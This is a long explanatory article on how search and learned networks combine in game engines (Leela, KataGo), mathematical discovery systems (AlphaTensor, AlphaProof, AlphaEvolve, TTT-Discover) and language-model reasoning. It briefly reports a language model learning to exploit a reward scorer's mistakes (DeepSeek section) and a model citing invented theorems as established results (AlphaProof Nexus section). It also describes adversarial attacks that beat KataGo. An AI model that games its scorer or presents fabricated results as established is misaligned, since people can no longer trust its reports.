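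Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, because the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

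This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. But with the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore rejected moves. Puzzles often require a sacrifice or a check, so making the network bolder would help with many of them even if it had never found the solution. The puzzle results don't show whether a bolder network would play whole games better.

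When the team ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target was not the cause of the failures. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

### One missed checkmate, traced feature by feature

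In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced such an error in more detail in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of simpler features, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognise, such as a pawn or a square that a rook defends. They could then switch features on or off and see how the move probabilities changed.

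In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The network did take account of some relevant facts. When the researchers made it treat h7 as defended by Black's rook, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, which makes sense because the move would no longer be checkmate.

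Surprisingly, White's own pawn on g2 lowered the probability of the winning move, even though it has no part in the checkmate. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised that probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the queen look protected, which makes the network less likely to move it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third candidate also moved the queen, and its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.3%.

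Across many other positions, BT4 evaluated its two leading moves largely separately. Only about 7% of the most influential features for either move were shared by both, though this is more than the 0.17% expected by chance. This separation slightly resembles a search that examines several branches, but the network's design encourages it, because BT4 calculates each move's score from the move's start and end squares. The detailed account also rests mainly on one position in one network.

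These studies support an answer between the two explanations. Leela's networks follow the consequences of some moves, usually only a short way ahead and in familiar tactical patterns, but they combine the results with general preferences that can outweigh them. The networks can miss a mate in one, which a program that checked every legal move for checkmate would always find.

### An opponent that loses to amateurs and beats KataGo

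Go is a harder test, because an attacker can steer the game towards positions that the network judges badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by a refined version of AlphaZero's method. They trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent.

The adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. As it improved, the researchers had it play stronger versions of KataGo and then let KataGo search more.

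The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, which exposed a deeper weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large loop of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the loop and captures it.

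This cyclic attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule. "Visits" here means the amount of search before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. This increase of about 2,400 times in search reduced the adversary's wins by only a quarter. The win rates at 1 million and 10 million visits have margins of error of 11 or 12 percentage points, so the drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is clear, but the rate of decline between 1 million and 10 million is uncertain.

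KataGo's value output typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary lost to amateurs, so its wins over KataGo did not come from being good at Go. It used just 600 visits a move, and its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones. Other players have since used the method to beat several leading Go programs besides KataGo.

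The attack creates positions that rarely arise otherwise, so the adversary's win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games. KataGo had been in wide use for years before anyone was known to have exploited such positions.

### How well the defences held

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that with this training, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search.

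In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which would fail on large loops.

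New attacks broke all three defences. The table also includes results from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 network and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | same attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
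| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | cyclic, "atari" version | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of defence | same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

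In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other attacks are variations on the loop. A person who understands the original loop can defend against the variations about as easily as against the original, but what KataGo learned from one version did not reliably carry over to the next.

The defences still increased the computation attackers needed. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find varied attacks with less computation.

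Since the transformer was defeated, the convolutional design is probably not the cause, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. When a program plays only against itself, both sides share a blind spot, so neither learns to exploit it. The network's mistaken estimates can then persist through millions of games because no result contradicts them.

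### Chess positions outside the training data

Even without an attacker, networks perform worse as positions become less familiar. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench data to predict Stockfish's best move. To test it on a type of position it had never seen, they first removed from the data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as those with three white queens.

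| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed type | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Fischer Random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks, 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had learned the rules much more generally than it had learned good play. It almost always chose legal moves, even on boards crowded with knights, though nothing forced it to. It still chose moves well in unusual puzzles, but not in most other unfamiliar positions.

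Measuring agreement with Stockfish's moves exaggerates some of the decline. A puzzle usually has only one good move, while a starting position has several, so a different choice may be just as good. In the positions full of knights, Black has only a king, and White could win in many ways.

Whole games give a fairer comparison. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished 115 Elo points above the level 2 version in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Fischer Random chess, a swing of about 240 points. Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start, so it loses less strength when the opening is unfamiliar.

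The network's Lichess ratings were almost the same in the two games, 1,550 and 1,571. Human players also rely on openings they know, which may explain why shuffling the pieces did not put the network at a disadvantage against them. Both ratings are modest, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest searchless networks would adapt.

In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the network came last. Playing Black, it had to capture every white piece instead of giving checkmate, and its training had never rewarded that goal. It still won 76 of 250 games as Black.

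### Which errors search can repair

Search can usually correct a poor choice of move if the network's value output is sound. In 97% of the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move its policy chose, so looking one move ahead would have exposed nearly all of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues confirmed that the full engine finds the right move given enough search, although the final layer's bias toward cautious moves makes it search longer.

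The cyclic positions in Go are harder to correct because the value output stays wrong until shortly before the capture, so KataGo appears to be winning in nearly every position its search examines. Its policy can make matters worse by giving the attacker's best moves low priors. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* speculates that some attacks delay the capture so long that the search would need an enormous number of visits to find it. That would explain why eight times more search nearly eliminated one attack, while others still won about half their games at 65,536 visits.

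Judgement learned from search is therefore most reliable in positions like those in the training games, and extra search only partly protects against errors elsewhere. Playing without search can also lead a network into less familiar positions. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's training games come from a player that searches, while the raw network makes weaker moves and so reaches different positions. The training data covers these positions less well, and they arise even in ordinary games where no opponent is trying to exploit the network.

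## AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve: the method applied to mathematics

Self-play works in Go because the rules settle who has won, so every finished game gives the network a reliable result to learn from. Some mathematical work has the same property, since a computer can check whether a proposed scheme multiplies matrices correctly, or whether every step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. DeepMind has built several systems around such checks. AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaProof (announced in 2024) each train a network on the results of its own searches, as AlphaZero does. AlphaEvolve (2025) searches with a language model but does not train it further.

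### Matrix multiplication as a game for one player

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The textbook way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. Programs can cut larger matrices into blocks and apply the same method to the blocks, so a 4×4 product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

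In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game. The starting position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, that records which products each entry of the answer needs. For 2×2 matrices it is a 4×4×4 array with eight 1s and zeros everywhere else. Each move specifies one multiplication. The player chooses a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix (weights u), a weighted sum from the second (weights v), and how much of their product to add to each entry of the answer (weights w). The program then subtracts that contribution from the array. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the player loses a point for every move.

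A finished game of R moves therefore writes the starting tensor T as a sum of R simple pieces:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Here u⊗v⊗w is the array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is the product of the ith number in u, the jth in v and the kth in w. Each piece requires one multiplication, so a shorter game gives a faster algorithm.

Strassen's scheme shows why positions in this game are hard to judge. One of its seven multiplications is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which it adds to the top-left and bottom-right entries of the answer. This contributes eight terms, only two of which belong in the entry they are added to. Playing this move first removes two of the array's 1s and adds six −1s, so the number of nonzero entries rises from 8 to 12. A player who judged positions by counting nonzero entries would reject it in favour of the textbook method, which removes one entry with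 every move but needs eight moves instead of seven.

The game also has far more possible moves per turn than Go, which has at most 362. In the simplest version for 4×4 matrices, where every weight is 0 or 1, each of u, v and w has 16 entries, which gives about 2^48, or 280 trillion, possible moves. AlphaTensor's network cannot list a probability for every move, so its search considers only a sample that the network proposes. Otherwise it trains much as AlphaZero does. The team also generated practice positions by adding random moves together to make a tensor with a known solution. According to Google DeepMind (2022), the program started without any existing multiplication algorithms, rediscovered Strassen's and then found faster ones.

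AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, because it relies on cancellations that fail for ordinary numbers. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers, and so for ordinary ones too. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system, which was not designed for matrices, improved the best known schemes for 14 matrix multiplication problems in all.

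AlphaTensor learned from its searches, but its lasting product is a short list of formulas that anyone can use without the network or the search. One exceptional game was enough to produce such a list, even if the network played the others badly.

### Proof states as positions and tactics as moves

AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero method to proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which consists of the available facts and the goals that remain to be proved. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

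The statement that 0 + 1 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n can be proved by induction. The induction tactic replaces the statement with two goals: to prove the formula for n = 0, and to prove that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Further tactics can rearrange the algebra until both goals are proved. In AlphaProof's game, each proof state is a position, each tactic is a move, and a win is a state with no goals left.

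AlphaProof's moves are tactics, written as text. A tactic can contain any formula, so there is no complete list of legal moves, and AlphaProof uses a language model to propose them. AlphaGo's search could eventually reach any legal move, but AlphaProof's can try only the tactics that its model has proposed, so it depends more heavily on the model. If a proof needs an unusual auxiliary formula that the model never proposes, visiting the same few tactics more often will not help.

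The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), written before DeepMind published the details, describes a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, instead describes a reward of −1 for each tactic. The value of a state is then minus the number of tactics remaining, so the search favours shorter proofs and can distinguish a nearly finished proof from one that has hardly begun.

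### When one step leaves several goals

At most points in a proof, the search needs only one of the available tactics to work, so if one of five leads to a proof, it can ignore the other four. Induction, however, leaves two goals, and the search must prove both. If it treated them as alternatives, it would prove the easy case, n = 0, and count the whole problem as solved.

AlphaProof marks such a split with a special point in its tree, called a product node. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by the team member Julian Schrittwieser, the search passes back the value of the hardest goal below that point. Suppose the network estimates that the case n = 0 needs one more tactic and the other case needs six. The induction tactic itself costs 1, so the state before it has the value

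−1 + min(−1, −6) = −7

Taking the minimum resembles minimax. AlphaProof has no opponent, but the effect is the same as letting an opponent choose which goal it must prove. A tactic that leaves one impossible goal is useless, just as a chess move is useless if one reply refutes it.

The rule also keeps the penalty small when a tactic divides a problem into many easy parts. If a tactic leaves ten goals that need three steps each, counting only the hardest goal gives a value of −4, while adding up the steps for all ten would give −31. The value therefore measures the longest chain of steps rather than the total length of the proof.

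### Eighty million problems to practise on

A Go program creates its own practice positions by playing, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove, and people have written much less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate problems into Lean. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* on the DAIR.AI Academy site, the translator turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements, and succeeded on the first attempt about 60% of the time.

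With a success rate like that, many of the statements must differ from the problems they came from. This does limited harm, because Lean can usually still check a mistranslated statement. The statement may be false, but AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that training reinforces the language model with each verified proof, which helps it solve harder problems later. The team ran this process on millions of problems over several weeks.

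Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength, since both sides improve together. A fixed collection of problems doesn't get harder as the network improves. If most of the problems are too easy, the network learns little, and if they are too hard, it finds no proofs to learn from. Ars Technica's *DeepMind's latest* (2025) reports that after a few weeks AlphaProof did well on most benchmarks taken from school competitions but still struggled with the hardest problems.

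### Test-time reinforcement learning: training for one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of a problem it cannot solve, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains its network on the proofs it finds. It then returns to the original problem with the retrained network. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports using millions of variants for a single problem.

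The network needs the variants because it has no successful proof to learn from if every attempt at the original problem fails. MuZero had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge. A variant might replace a general number with 3, assume an extra condition or weaken an inequality. The network will be able to prove some of these, and the tactics it uses may also work on the original.

This is distillation for a single problem. The network still learns from the results of searches, but only on problems close to the one it is trying to solve. Training then has much the same advantage that Jones saw in search, because the network no longer has to become better at mathematics in general.

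But all of this training is done for a single problem, so the method makes sense only if a search with the original network would take even longer or never succeed.

There is some evidence that even a long search with a fixed network leaves solvable problems unsolved. The same DAIR.AI summary reports that test-time reinforcement learning solved 15 percentage points more problems than extensive tree search alone. But some of this gain may come from using more computation, because generating millions of variants and searching for their proofs also takes a great deal of it. The result therefore doesn't give a rate of exchange like the one Jones measured for Hex.

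### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the result does not depend on the automatic translator. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

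AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 found its proof within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of the problem, but AlphaProof took up to three days to solve its problems. AlphaProof's test-time training ran during the contest and continued until the program found a full solution.

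Some of the problems asked for an answer, such as all the pairs of numbers with a certain property, as well as a proof. According to a passage of the published paper quoted in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, rather than AlphaProof to generate hundreds of candidate answers. The correct answer was among them in all four such problems. AlphaProof failed to prove one of the four, a combinatorics problem, so guessing the answer was sometimes much easier than proving it.

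The Olympiad result supports the use of learned guidance in proof search, but it offers little evidence that this guidance reduces the amount of search needed. After weeks of training, AlphaProof reached its best performance by using days of computation on individual problems. A year later, Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level faster by writing its proofs in ordinary language.

### AlphaEvolve: search with a fixed model

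AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can score any proposed solution. A user supplies the scoring program and a starting solution, also written as a program. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with their scores, and a language model writes changes to the chosen program.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and measures how good it is.
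4. The new version goes into the database with its score.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. In AlphaGo's terms, the language model acts as the policy and measured scores replace the value network, although scores do not always show which program will lead to the best descendants.

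The language model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve stores everything it learns about a problem in its database, which the model can use only through the prompt. After a run, the model is no better at the next problem than it was before. AlphaEvolve did find code that sped up training for the language models it uses, but it did not distil its searches into them.

AlphaEvolve searched for a program that could find matrix multiplication schemes, and the program it developed found the scheme with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues describe this scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years. It saves only one multiplication in 49, but the saving compounds when a program applies the scheme recursively to the blocks of a larger matrix. After ten levels, enough for matrices with about a million rows, it reduces the number of multiplications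 by about 19%.

The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find the best possible construction of some kind. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve supports the guidance claim, at least loosely. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models, needed millions of samples from them and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. But the two systems also differ in other ways. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of code and needed an evaluation that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines and includes more information in its prompts, and evaluating one candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computation. The thousandfold drop in samples therefore does not mean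 that computation fell by the same factor.

### Updating the model while it searches

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines AlphaEvolve's kind of search with AlphaProof's idea of training on a single problem. Its method, TTT-Discover, has the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b write 512 candidate solutions, then updates the model's weights to favour the best ones. It repeats this 50 times, making 25,600 attempts for about $500.

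One of their test problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. It concerns ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. For each whole number k, we count the pairs in which the number from A exceeds the number from B by exactly k. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. If A is the upper half of the numbers, the difference k = n occurs n times. Better divisions reduce the largest count to about 0.38n, and the problem is to find the exact constant as n grows. Any specific construction proves an upper bound on this constant, and smaller bounds are better.

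| Method | Do the weights change during the run? | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Best human construction | – | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | no | 0.380924 |
| OpenEvolve, with gpt-oss-120b | no | 0.380965 |
| 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b | no | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover, with gpt-oss-120b | yes | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve by 0.000048, which is 16 times AlphaEvolve's own improvement on the human record. But independent attempts by the same model, without training or reusing earlier solutions, gained 0.000018 of that. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, did worse than these independent attempts, partly because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. Mathematicians had proved that the constant is at least 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap.

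The method set a record on one inequality from mathematical analysis, did slightly worse than AlphaEvolve on another, and matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of training and search on an engineering task, writing fast code for an H100 graphics chip. Here "search" means starting new attempts from earlier solutions instead of from scratch. Every version made the same number of attempts, and the table gives the running time, in microseconds, of each version's best code.

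| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

On this task, training was valuable only in combination with search. Training alone reduced the running time by less than 2%, while search alone reduced it by 61%. Adding training to the search reduced it by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human entry, at 1,371. These are single runs on one non-mathematical task, but the differences are large.

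The rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on closely follows AlphaGo's selection formula, but it uses the best result a solution has led to instead of the average, because only one excellent result is needed. A much simpler rule, which usually takes the best solution so far, reached 1,329 microseconds, so reusing earlier work mattered far more than the exact formula.

The training objective also favours the best result over the average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to how far its score is from the average. TTT-Discover weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β sets how strongly to favour high scores. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 2:

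| Score | Ordinary push | TTT-Discover's push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | +2.10 |

The ordinary rule neither reinforces nor discourages the two average attempts, while TTT-Discover's rule makes them less likely and strongly reinforces the best one. With the ordinary rule, training and search together reached 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than search with fixed weights.

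Favouring the highest scores can also make a model abandon an approach before it has had time to work. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for curiosity, which encourages the model to explore directions whose value is not yet clear. On six mathematical problems, with models of 8 to 235 billion parameters, CURIO beat a matched version without that reward on five and equalled the best reported result on the sixth, circle packing. Its programs also varied more in structure.

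Yuksekgonul and colleagues justify training at test time partly by arguing that learning "has often superseded search" on hard problems such as Go. That isn't true of the strongest play in Go, since AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without its search. Their own experiment doesn't support the claim either, because taking search away from TTT-Discover removed nearly all the benefit of training.

TTT-Discover also needs scores that can improve gradually. A bound of 0.38090 is better than one of 0.38092, and the model can learn from the difference. A proof is either complete or not, so the method cannot yet work on most theorems.

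### AlphaProof Nexus: a general model takes over most of the work

AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, relies mainly on a general language model. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs in Lean and uses the error messages to try again. It can leave gaps by writing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts instead of a proof. The full version of the system can use AlphaProof to fill these gaps, and it keeps a shared database of partial proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

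Partial proofs have no natural score, since Lean checks only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper Gemini model therefore compares them on how plausible, clear and original they look. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings and uses a formula related to AlphaGo's to decide which partial proof to develop next. The ratings serve the same purpose as a value network, but they come from prompting a general model instead of training one on the results of searches.

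The team ran the full system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, or variants of them. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. For a problem in optimisation, the researchers let the system change an algorithm's step sizes as well as search for a proof. It found new step sizes and proved that they make the algorithm converge faster.

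One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof can work together. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large N. The answer is no. In one run, Gemini divided the proof into four parts and passed them to AlphaProof, which proved three. Gemini then split the remaining, difficult part into smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved them all.

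Lean guarantees only that a proof matches its formal statement. The system first solved problem 125 using a different definition of density from the one intended, then solved it again after the team corrected the statement. Failed attempts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved step that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Others relied on theorems that the model had invented and described as established results. Lean prevented both kinds of mistake from passing as a finished proof.

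Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler systems on the nine solved problems. AlphaProof's tree search, used alone, solved none. A basic loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used only Lean's feedback, without AlphaProof or the shared database, solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler systems on two of the harder problems, including number 125, but cost about twice as much on most of the others.

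This comparison may be unfair to the basic loop. The team chose the nine problems because the full system had solved them, which excluded any problem that only the basic loop would solve. The comparison also disadvantages AlphaProof, whose standalone test used tree search without training on variants of each problem.

Even so, the specialised tree search had become an optional tool within two years of the Olympiad result. Aarhus University, where one of the authors works, says the strongest current systems for research mathematics are mostly general language models inside programs that let them use tools and try again. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

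The method still relied on search. The full system could make up to 3,000 rounds of attempts on each problem, and the team ran the basic loop 100 times on each of the nine problems. Language models wrote and revised whole arguments, whereas AlphaProof had chosen one tactic at a time. The quality of the model was decisive. With smaller Gemini models, the same basic loop solved none of the nine problems.

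## Language models: why reinforcement learning on long reasoning displaced tree search

Most language models that reason at length now work without a tree search, as does the basic loop in AlphaProof Nexus. Researchers tried to apply AlphaZero's method to ordinary text, but they had trouble with the visit counts that show which moves to prefer and the value estimates that let a search stop early.

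### Visit counts when no sentence comes up twice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tree search could treat each token as a move, but an argument would then take several thousand moves. Researchers usually treat a sentence or a line as one move instead. This makes the tree shallower but gives every position an enormous number of possible moves. Even if a 20-token sentence had only two plausible choices for each token, the model could write about a million sentences.

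In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang points out that a language model will most likely never sample the same continuation twice. AlphaGo's selection formula compares how often the search has tried each move, and these counts provide little information when continuations don't repeat. If a search samples 100 next sentences and all are different, each has one visit, so the training target is 1% for every sentence and doesn't show which was best. In Go, 100 simulations might put 70 visits on one move, and AlphaGo Zero learned from such uneven counts.

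Some of those 100 sentences will also mean the same thing. "Let n be even" and "Assume that n is even" start separate branches, and the search doesn't use results from one in the other.

One remedy is to sample a few candidate sentences at each point and search only among those. Visits then build up again, but the search can't find an idea that is missing from the candidates. AlphaProof has the same limit, though Lean checks each of its tactics.

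### What half an argument is worth

An unfinished argument is harder to judge than a Go position, which shows nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game. One wrong sign can ruin a calculation while leaving the text almost unchanged. But the model may notice the error a page later and go back, so even a perfect check of the latest step would not show how likely the attempt is to succeed.

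Researchers can estimate the value of an unfinished argument by having the model complete it many times and counting the correct answers, much as early Go programs used playouts. This takes a lot of computation. For an attempt of 8,800 tokens divided into 50 steps, completing it 20 times from each step means writing about 4.4 million tokens, 500 times as many as the attempt itself. If the true chance of success at some step was 50%, the estimate would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

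### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into both problems while developing R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers had the model mark off separate reasoning steps and searched for answers using MCTS guided by a value model they had already trained. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process, as in AlphaZero.

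MCTS could improve the model's answers when a ready-made value model guided it, but the team could not get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model itself. They limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, and the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge individual steps well. AlphaZero's loop depends on the value estimates improving along with the policy, so this problem alone could have stalled the team's attempt.

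DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct. They also concluded that a language model trained against such a scorer will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek gives no scores for either experiment and says its failures don't mean these methods can't work.

### Where tree search has helped

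In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaZero's search on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and Game24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a value network to go with it. Each line of text counted as one move.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. "Best of 32" means the model wrote 32 complete solutions and the value network picked one.

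| Method | Amount of search | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | none | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| AlphaZero's search | small | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| AlphaZero's search | medium | 56.7 | 84.3 |
| AlphaZero's search | large | 53.6 | 82.9 |
| Modified search | small | 55.1 | 71.6 |
| Modified search | medium | 57.9 | 83.4 |
| Modified search | large | 58.4 | 85.3 |

In Game24, even the small tree searches beat best of 32 by about 20 points while generating fewer tokens, so the gain did not come from extra text. But Game24 is close to a board game. The first step has at most 36 possibilities (six pairs of numbers, with up to six results each), and the remaining numbers describe the position completely. On the word problems, where the text is less constrained, the best average was only 5 points above best of 32.

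AlphaZero's search also got worse with more computation. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that, on the problems it got wrong, it had spent most of its visits on a few continuations. Their modified version, based on Gumbel AlphaZero, spreads the visits more evenly. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it tries each candidate once, then the best four twice more, then the best two another four times. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing this repeated halving of the candidates reduced accuracy from 60.1% to 55.4%.

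These experiments used an older model that had not learned to reason at length, so tree search might add less to a newer one. DeepSeek suggests that MCTS could complement R1's reasoning, but its evidence is for a simpler method, in which R1 attempts each problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised R1's accuracy on one mathematics competition from 79.8% to 86.7%.

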